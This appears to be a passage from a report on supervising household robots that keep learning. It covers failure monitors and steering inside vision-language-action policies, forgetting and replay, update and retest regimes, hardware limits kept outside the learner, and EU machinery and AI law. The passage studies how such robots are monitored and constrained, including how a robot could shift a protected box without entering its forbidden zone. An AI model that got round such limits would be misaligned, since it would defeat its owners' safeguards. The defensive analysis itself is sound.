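In simulation, the researchers moved and turned objects until π0.5 failed 30% of the time. A monitor that used the named features scored 0.991, and one that used all the activations without names scored 0.988. The first caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 95% and 6% for the second.

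The results on a physical arm were much weaker. The same kind of monitor reached 0.70 on a task with a pot and a stove and 0.60 on stacking cups, and the margins of error included chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, which contained little failure to analyse because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. A variant they had chosen in advance caught 8 of 11 failures at the stove, with one false alarm. It typically caught them two seconds before the operator stepped in, which would be enough time to halt a gripper on its way to a medicine box.

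The explanations were less reliable than the alarms. A language model turns MIND's readings into a short note, using only the named concepts. The notes identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases on OpenVLA and in 3 of 8 on the physical stove task. They sometimes confused failing to grasp a lid with failing to put it down. An owner who chose her next lesson from these notes would often teach the wrong step.

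### Changing what the policy computes

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered robots without training an autoencoder. They looked at which words each neuron made more likely, grouped neurons whose words shared a meaning, such as "slow" or "up", and held each group at a fixed value. In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved 28% further on average when they did this with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" groups.

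The next test used a real UR5 arm, which had learned from 75 demonstrations at different heights to put a toy penguin in a basket. Over ten attempts, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and had more effect than adding the word "low" to the instruction. The "high" neurons made little difference. In a similar test with a toy seal, the "slow" neurons worked and the "fast" neurons did not. However, the program only calculated the slow movements at each step while the arm followed its normal policy, so the test does not show whether a robot steered this way would still finish the job.

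In a more drastic intervention, Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during one task and wrote them into the same policy while it was running with a different scene and instruction. In simulation, π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The effect was much weaker in two other models, at 52.1% and 57.0%.

When a UR10e arm was instructed to put a toy in a bowl, the recorded activations made it stack blocks instead in all 26 attempts. When it was instructed to stack blocks, they made it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 attempts. Without the recorded activations, the robot never did the wrong task in 49 attempts, and with random changes of the same size it did so once in 48. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 attempts.

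Grant and colleagues replaced the activations near the end of π0.5's action network, where the program has already turned what it sees into a movement, so the result resembles playing back a recording. Without the replacement, the same robot went to the object's new position. The late layers therefore seem to hold coordinates, but the robot could still work out new ones from what it saw. This supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the policy stores movements tied to places on the table and has no real concept of the object.

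### The dispute over opening the skull

Weng objects to working inside the network because handmade representations are brittle and because, as Weng and Zhang put it, a distributed representation, whose content is spread over many numbers, is not necessarily about any particular object.

The first objection has experimental support. Grant and colleagues replaced some of π0.5's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction that preserved over 95% of their variation. Success fell from 89.9% to 3.3% because the autoencoder had averaged the activations across the steps of the upcoming movement. Removing single features often had no effect, apparently because others carried the same information. But in most layers of two models' action networks, 40% or more of these removals lowered success by at least 50 percentage points. Someone who removes a feature to correct a bad habit may therefore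 leave the habit unchanged, or leave the robot unable to do a task such as clearing cups.

Gentler edits exist. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* looks for the smallest change that brings a probe's reading into the wanted range. For a probe that calculates w · h + c from activations h, where w and c are fixed by its training, raising the reading by d takes the change

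Δh = d · w / ‖w‖²

This is the smallest change in the numbers, but not necessarily the smallest change in behaviour. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) takes the content of the change from demonstrations and uses internal access only to select which attention heads, the parts of a network that combine information from different inputs, should learn from them. That is closer to teaching, although Weng would still object to someone choosing the heads after learning what the task is.

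His second objection is now somewhat weaker. The names that MIND gave its features still fit on new episodes, so a distributed representation can have parts with a stable meaning. But the networks in these tests had stopped learning, while a developmental robot keeps learning. Häon and colleagues found that a neuron's meaning can shift between models, tasks and times. When they compared a model before and after further training, the main change was in the neurons' links to actions, with only a modest effect on ordinary words. Anyone monitoring a robot that learns every day would have to keep checking that the names still apply.

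Neither objection is a reason to forbid looking inside, and SAIL's own researchers followed its speech learning on a screen. But inspection can become a form of editing when someone uses it to choose between trained robots. For example, a manufacturer might train 20 robots, inspect them all and sell copies of the one whose features look best. Michigan State University lists a paper in which Weng criticises a similar practice, picking the best of several trained networks by their validation results, as an "open-skull" search. A teacher who looks inside and then gives another lesson has not edited the network. She must still test the robot in the ordinary way afterwards, because a feature that looks right doesn't prove that the robot behaves correctly.

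### What an owner without technical skill could use

The household robot's owner will never inspect activations herself, but she could benefit from a tool that does it for her and gives her an early alarm or a note that the robot closed its gripper before it registered the cup. At the accuracy Ahmed and colleagues report, she should treat the note as a guess and check it, for example by putting the cup somewhere easier to see. A record of her lessons could help too, if the manufacturer or an independent tester could rerun them after an accident.

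The owner might also teach the representation directly. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, propose that people teach a robot which aspects of a task matter before teaching it the task. In one method, the feature trace, a person guides the robot from a situation where some quality is strong to one where it is weak. She could move the gripper from beside the medicine box to the far end of the table, and the robot would learn "closeness to the box" as a quantity it can use in every later task. Bobu and Peng cite earlier work in which such traces took far less human effort than other methods, but their paper reports no new experiments.

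They also want robots to detect when they lack a concept. If the owner keeps pushing the arm away from the box, and nothing the robot can represent would explain why, it could stop and ask her to teach the missing quality. But clumsy pushes look much like pushes that the robot lacks the concept to explain. A robot with a rich representation may also find a wrong explanation that fits, such as a dislike of red objects, and then it has no reason to ask.

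## Releasing and supervising a robot that goes on learning

Suppose the household robot passes its last trial with the medicine box on Sunday, and on Monday its owner teaches it to fold napkins. The program stores the new lesson by changing the same network that decides what the robot does about the box, so the robot may no longer treat the box as it did in the trial. The owner can't find out whether it does by watching it fold napkins.

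### Measuring forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill through later learning, as happened with the names of objects in the lessons that Ayub and colleagues studied. To measure it, a tester scores each skill just after the robot has learned it and again after the later lessons. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, average the differences and call the result backward transfer (BWT):

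BWT = [(c₁,ₖ − c₁,₁) + (c₂,ₖ − c₂,₂) + … + (cₖ₋₁,ₖ − cₖ₋₁,ₖ₋₁)] / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of tasks the robot has learned. The first number after each c identifies the task, and the second is how many tasks the robot had learned when the tester scored it on that task. A negative result means forgetting. The result excludes the newest task, because no lesson has followed it.

With invented scores, the household robot's record might look like this.

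| Skill, in the order taught | Success just after learning | Success after the last lesson | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the cups | 90% | 92% | +2 |
| Leave the medicine box | 98% | 70% | −28 |
| Wipe the table | 80% | 82% | +2 |
| Fold napkins | 85% | 85% | Not counted |

Its BWT is (2 − 28 + 2) / 3 = −8. The average loss is only eight points, but the robot now mishandles the medicine box in 30% of trials instead of 2%. The owner should look at the worst change as well as the average. She should also check the scores themselves, because BWT shows no loss for a skill the robot never learned.

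Zhu and colleagues trained the vision-language-action model π0.5 on demonstrations of five one-armed tasks, one after another, and separately on five two-armed tasks. They tested it on real arms and scored each task from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completed steps. The first four one-armed tasks averaged 99 points just after training and 18 at the end, a backward transfer (BWT) of −81.0. BWT for the two-armed tasks was −68.6. By the end, the robot scored 0 for hanging a cup on a rack, the second one-armed task it had learned.

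In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), the resistance depends on replay, which means mixing old recordings into the new training. Without replay, two large pretrained models lost 56 to 76 percentage points in simulation. With replay of a fifth of the old data, they ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 7, while small networks trained from scratch lost 13 to 25 points on average. With replay of only 2%, the large models lost roughly 10 to 20 points and the small ones 40 to 50.

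Zhu and colleagues argue that simulation understates forgetting. These figures give little support to that argument for training without replay, although the two studies score and average their results differently.

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, did find little forgetting without replay. Their simulated robots learned from their own attempts by on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the program trains only on what its current policy has just done. The program also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

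W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A might have 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

| Training | Replay | Change in earlier skills, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, real arms | None | −81.0 and −68.6 |
| Demonstrations, real arms | Yes | +1.5 and +1.9 |
| Demonstrations, simulation | None | −76 to −56 |
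| Demonstrations, simulation | Yes | −8 to +7 |
| Own attempts with LoRA, simulation | None | −1.0 to +2.4 |

Hu and colleagues report that forgetting increased significantly when they removed the large pretrained model, LoRA or the on-policy training. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (2026) likewise contrasts on-policy learning with learning from fixed demonstrations, which quickly degrades old skills. On-policy learning probably preserves old skills better because the robot's own attempts stay close to what it already does.

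The result may not apply to an owner's lessons. Hu and colleagues' models succeeded in 56% to 83% of attempts before this training, so the training mostly improved skills they partly had. It also needed a success signal for every attempt, whereas the household robot's owner mainly gives demonstrations and corrections.

### How replay protects old skills

Ordinary training reduces the error on the current lesson and does not penalise damage to other skills. With replay, a change that spoils an old skill raises the training error, so training discourages it.

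In Zhu and colleagues' version, the program keeps a random selection of complete demonstrations in a memory divided equally among the tasks so far. At each training step, it draws from this memory with probability 0.2 and otherwise from the new task. By the fifth one-armed task, the memory held 25 of the 500 demonstrations of each earlier task. That was enough to raise BWT from −81.0 to +1.5.

Even a tenth of that memory, or two demonstrations of each earlier task, gave a BWT of +0.25, but a single demonstration of each gave −8.95. When the program used its memory with a probability of 0.05, BWT was −21.1. At 0.5 it was +8.68, but the robot learned new tasks less well. Zhu and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

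Random selection is risky for a rare but important lesson. Suppose the medicine box appears in only five of the owner's 500 recordings of table clearing, and the program keeps 25 at random. The probability that it keeps none of the five is about 0.95⁵, or 77%. The robot would then rehearse clearing tables without the exception. A program could keep every recording that shows the box, but somebody would have to mark those recordings as important.

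The right amount of replay also depends on what the robot learns next. When Zhu and colleagues alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks, the usual setting no longer protected the two-armed skills, apparently because training on one arm suppressed the movements of the other. They had to raise the replay probability to 0.3 and draw two-armed examples twice as often as one-armed ones. BWT over the ten tasks then averaged −2.7. A family that teaches its robot whatever comes up cannot make such an adjustment, because it has not planned the tasks in advance as researchers can.

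A robot that keeps no recordings, like SAIL, would need something else to rehearse, such as movements generated by its own network, which Fukushima and Tani used. These save memory and leave no recordings of the family's kitchen. However, if the network has learned a movement wrongly, it may rehearse the mistake.

### Freezing, updating in batches or learning continuously

Replay reduces forgetting but doesn't guarantee that an old test result still holds. The owner and the manufacturer have to decide when the robot may change.

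| Arrangement | How long a test result lasts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learning stops after the test | Until someone turns learning on again | No new skills or lasting corrections |
| Updates come in batches | Until the next update | Hours of retesting, and corrections that take effect late |
| Learning never stops | Until the next experience that changes the robot | No lasting test result |

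Freezing is the simplest arrangement if it covers everything the robot stores. A manufacturer might freeze the network but still let the robot update its map or its list of known objects, and either update could change what the robot does with the medicine box. A frozen robot can also fail because the home has changed. If the pharmacy starts packing the medicine in a white box, the robot may mistake the box for a cup and, because it can't learn, it will repeat the error.

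With batch updates, the robot acts on a tested copy of its policy while a second copy learns from the new lessons. The second copy replaces the first only after passing the tests. For this to work at home, the owner must be able to alter her robot, which NEO's owner cannot do directly.

A full retest takes a long time. If the robot has 20 skills and each needs 30 two-minute trials, the retest takes 20 × 30 × 2 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours. Retesting after weekly updates would take more than 1,000 hours a year. Even if a skill passes all 30 trials, its failure rate could still be about 10%.

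A tester who demands a perfect result would also reject good updates. A robot that fails at each skill only once in 1,000 trials on average has a 45% chance of failing at least once in the 600 trials. The tester therefore needs to decide beforehand how many failures, and of what kind, are enough to reject an update.

Severe forgetting takes far fewer trials to detect. A skill that now succeeds only one time in five has a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of succeeding three times in a row. Three trials of each of the 20 skills take two hours. The owner could run this short check after every update, add a longer series of trials with the medicine box, and save the full retest for larger changes. The short check would often miss small losses, since a skill that now fails one time in ten would still pass it 73% of the time.

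The total testing time also depends on whether the robots learn separately. If 1,000 robots each learn in their own homes, they all become different, and one round of full retests takes 20,000 hours. A manufacturer that trains one model for the whole fleet can test it once, but can't test it in each family's kitchen. Repeating a lesson also may not produce the same robot, because training involves random numbers. After each lesson, Fukushima and Tani trained their network 15 times from different random seeds and continued with the run that had the median final error.

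When an update fails, the manufacturer can return the robot to a saved copy. The copy needs to include the network weights, the robot's memory, its software version and settings such as the scale used to convert the network's outputs into movements. Zhu and colleagues found that π0.5 performed poorly when that scale changed between training and use. Restoring the copy doesn't undo what the robot has already done in the kitchen, and it discards every good lesson learned since the copy was saved. The robot can be trained on those lessons again only if someone has recorded them.

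A refresher may be enough instead. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, a few training steps restored skills that seemed lost, so the networks had kept some of the underlying knowledge. They could also keep traces of bad habits, although the study did not test this. A robot that has stopped reaching for the medicine box might start again after an unrelated lesson, which is another reason to include the box in every check.

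If a robot learns continuously, its behaviour can change after any test. Winkle and colleagues allow for an expert who permanently supervises a robot and approves its behaviour, which suits a therapist who is in the room anyway. But an owner who has to watch her robot clear the table gains little from having it do the job. If she wants to leave the room, she has to rely on limits that the learning cannot change.

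### Limits outside the learning program

A separate circuit can cap the speed of the arm, limit the force it applies, keep it out of a forbidden zone and cut power to the motors when someone presses a stop button. These limits are outside the learner only if the learning program can neither change their settings nor disable them. Ideally the circuit has its own processor and sensors, so that a fault in the learned network does not disable it.

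A robot carrying hot tea may need to put the cup down before it stops, so cutting the power is not always the safest response. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a more flexible arrangement called simplex. A complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple controller, verified by engineers, stands by, and a monitor switches control to the simple one when necessary. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the older Boeing 747.

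The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. Engineers therefore work out the set R of situations from which the simple controller can always do so. If the learned policy proposes action u in situation x, the monitor allows it only if

f(x, u) ∈ R

where f(x, u) is the situation that would follow. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

For the household robot, the simple controller could be a brake that stops the gripper before it enters a forbidden zone around the medicine box. The gripper is then in R as long as its distance D from the zone satisfies

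D > vt + v² / 2a

Here v is the speed towards the zone, t the delay before the brake acts and a the deceleration. With a speed of 0.25 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the gripper needs 0.05 + 0.031 metres, or about 8 cm, to stop. At 0.1 metres per second it needs only 2.5 cm. The monitor can therefore let the robot take a cup near the zone if the robot moves slowly. A cup that touches the box lies inside the zone, so the owner has to clear it herself.

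These calculations don't use anything the robot has learned, so a new lesson cannot invalidate them. But they depend on the brakes, the sensors and the assumed delay, which somebody has to maintain and check. If the robot picks up something much heavier than the engineers assumed, it may need more room to stop.

Such limits guarantee only what engineers can state using simple measurements. The robot can stay within all of them while removing the medicine box slowly and gently. Lifting a 300-gram mug takes a force of about 3 newtons, while lifting a 100-gram box takes about 1. Any force limit that lets the robot clear mugs therefore also lets it remove the medicine box, and a speed limit only slows the removal.

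A forbidden zone comes closer to what the owner wants, but it covers a fixed place, so it stops protecting the box if somebody moves it to the other end of the table. The zone could follow the box if a camera recognised it, but then the limit would depend on another learned network. A radio tag on the box would be simpler, but it would fail if the family bought a new box and forgot to move the tag. The robot can also shift the box without entering the zone, for example by pulling the tablecloth. Keeping the medicine in a locked cupboard would be more reliable than any of these limits, although the owner could no longer keep the box on the table.

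The designer must also decide whether the learning program counts these automatic stops as experience, which raises the same problem as an owner's interruptions.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term its list of definitions does not include. An independent body must assess any safety component that has such behaviour, uses machine learning and ensures a safety function. If a system of this kind is part of a larger machine, the body has to assess the system but not the rest of the machine.

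Whether independent assessment is required therefore depends on which part of the robot learns. If the household robot learns to clear cups while a fixed circuit limits its speed and force, the learned policy does not need independent assessment on this ground. A learning network that detects people and slows the arm does need it. The Regulation exempts software that cannot learn and only carries out programmed functions. It is less clear whether this exemption covers a network that learned in the factory and has been frozen since.

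Any self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operator may change its settings or rules during learning if the change could create a hazard. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the way the machine is meant to evolve.

The machine must be able to record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year. It must also log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and the log must cover the five years after each upload. These records are only for showing a national authority that the machine complies, if the authority makes a reasoned request. These clauses don't give an owner the right to see the records, for example to find out why her medicine box disappeared.

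Two other rules would help her more directly. The machine must be able to show at any time, in an easily accessible form, which software it needs to operate safely, so she could check whether that software has changed since her last test. Manufacturers must design machines so that users can test the safety functions where applicable. The European Union also tells designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which counts against relying on her to watch the arm all evening.

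The owner would probably not need to have the robot reassessed after an ordinary lesson. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. A manufacturer that sells a robot for teaching at home has foreseen that people will teach it. Removing the robot's force limit, however, would probably require a new assessment.

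However, the Regulation may not cover the household robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment, and gives a Wi-Fi-connected washing machine as one example. A robot that clears tables might count as such an appliance, but the exclusion does not make clear whether a mobile robot with arms that learns many tasks would.

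The Regulation does not apply yet. Its original text set 14 January 2027 as the starting date, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* moved the repeal of the older Machinery Directive to 20 January 2027. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, gives 20 January 2027 as the date the new rules start.

### The AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate feedback loops or reduce the risk of them as far as possible. In these loops, biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if the household robot pushed the medicine box to the edge of the table and then learned from its own recordings that boxes belong there, each evening's mistake would make the next more likely.

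Under Article 43, a system that has been substantially modified must undergo a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes through learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This condition is hard to meet for a developmental robot. The provider could document limits on speed, force and working area, but could hardly document what each family will teach the robot, because its designer doesn't know that in advance.

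In July 2026 the EU changed how these articles apply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, 2 August 2028. The Omnibus itself, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the Act's heavier than expected burden to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national assessment bodies.

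For machinery, the Omnibus went beyond a delay and moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that this was done because applying both laws together might lead to overlaps. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French organisation for the prevention of occupational risks, says that the move excludes machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems. In principle, a manufacturer no longer needs a separate assessment under the AI Act. EUROGIP adds that the main technical requirements will go into the Machinery Regulation instead. Articles 15 and 43 of the AI Act therefore no longer apply directly to a learning robot that counts as machinery.

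They could still matter for a household robot that counts as radio equipment, which the original AI Act listed in Section A. They would apply only if the robot's AI qualified as high-risk, and AI used as a safety component qualifies only if the product also needs third-party assessment. The European Union has now narrowed what counts as a safety function. The provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and systems that serve only automation or convenience do not qualify. A policy for clearing cups would probably not qualify, even if its mistakes could deprive someone of medicine.

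### Robot safety standards

Standards describe in more detail how manufacturers can meet these legal requirements. Following them is voluntary, but if the EU has formally recognised a standard, a product that meets it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Standards for learning machines are still incomplete. Before the Omnibus was adopted, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) wrote that manufacturers could rely on standards developed for the AI Act until specific AI standards for machinery were available. Without harmonised standards, manufacturers would still have to assess the risks according to the current state of technology.

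ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots, and is the closest match for the household robot. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and includes rules for people and robots that share a workspace. ISO 13850 covers emergency stops. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses both using AI inside a safety function and using conventional safety functions to supervise AI-controlled equipment. The second approach keeps the limits outside the learner.

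ISO 13849-1 shows why engineers prefer simple circuits for those limits. It grades the safety-related parts of a control system by their probability of dangerous failure. At performance level d, the second strictest, the probability is below one in a million per hour. Demonstrating that by trials alone would take about three million hours, or more than 340 years, without a dangerous failure. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of the components and the way the circuit combines and checks them, which nobody can do for a network whose weights have just changed.

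Even the stop circuit is more complicated in a humanoid, because a robot that balances on two legs may fall on someone when its motors lose power. In 2025 an ISO group was working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance.
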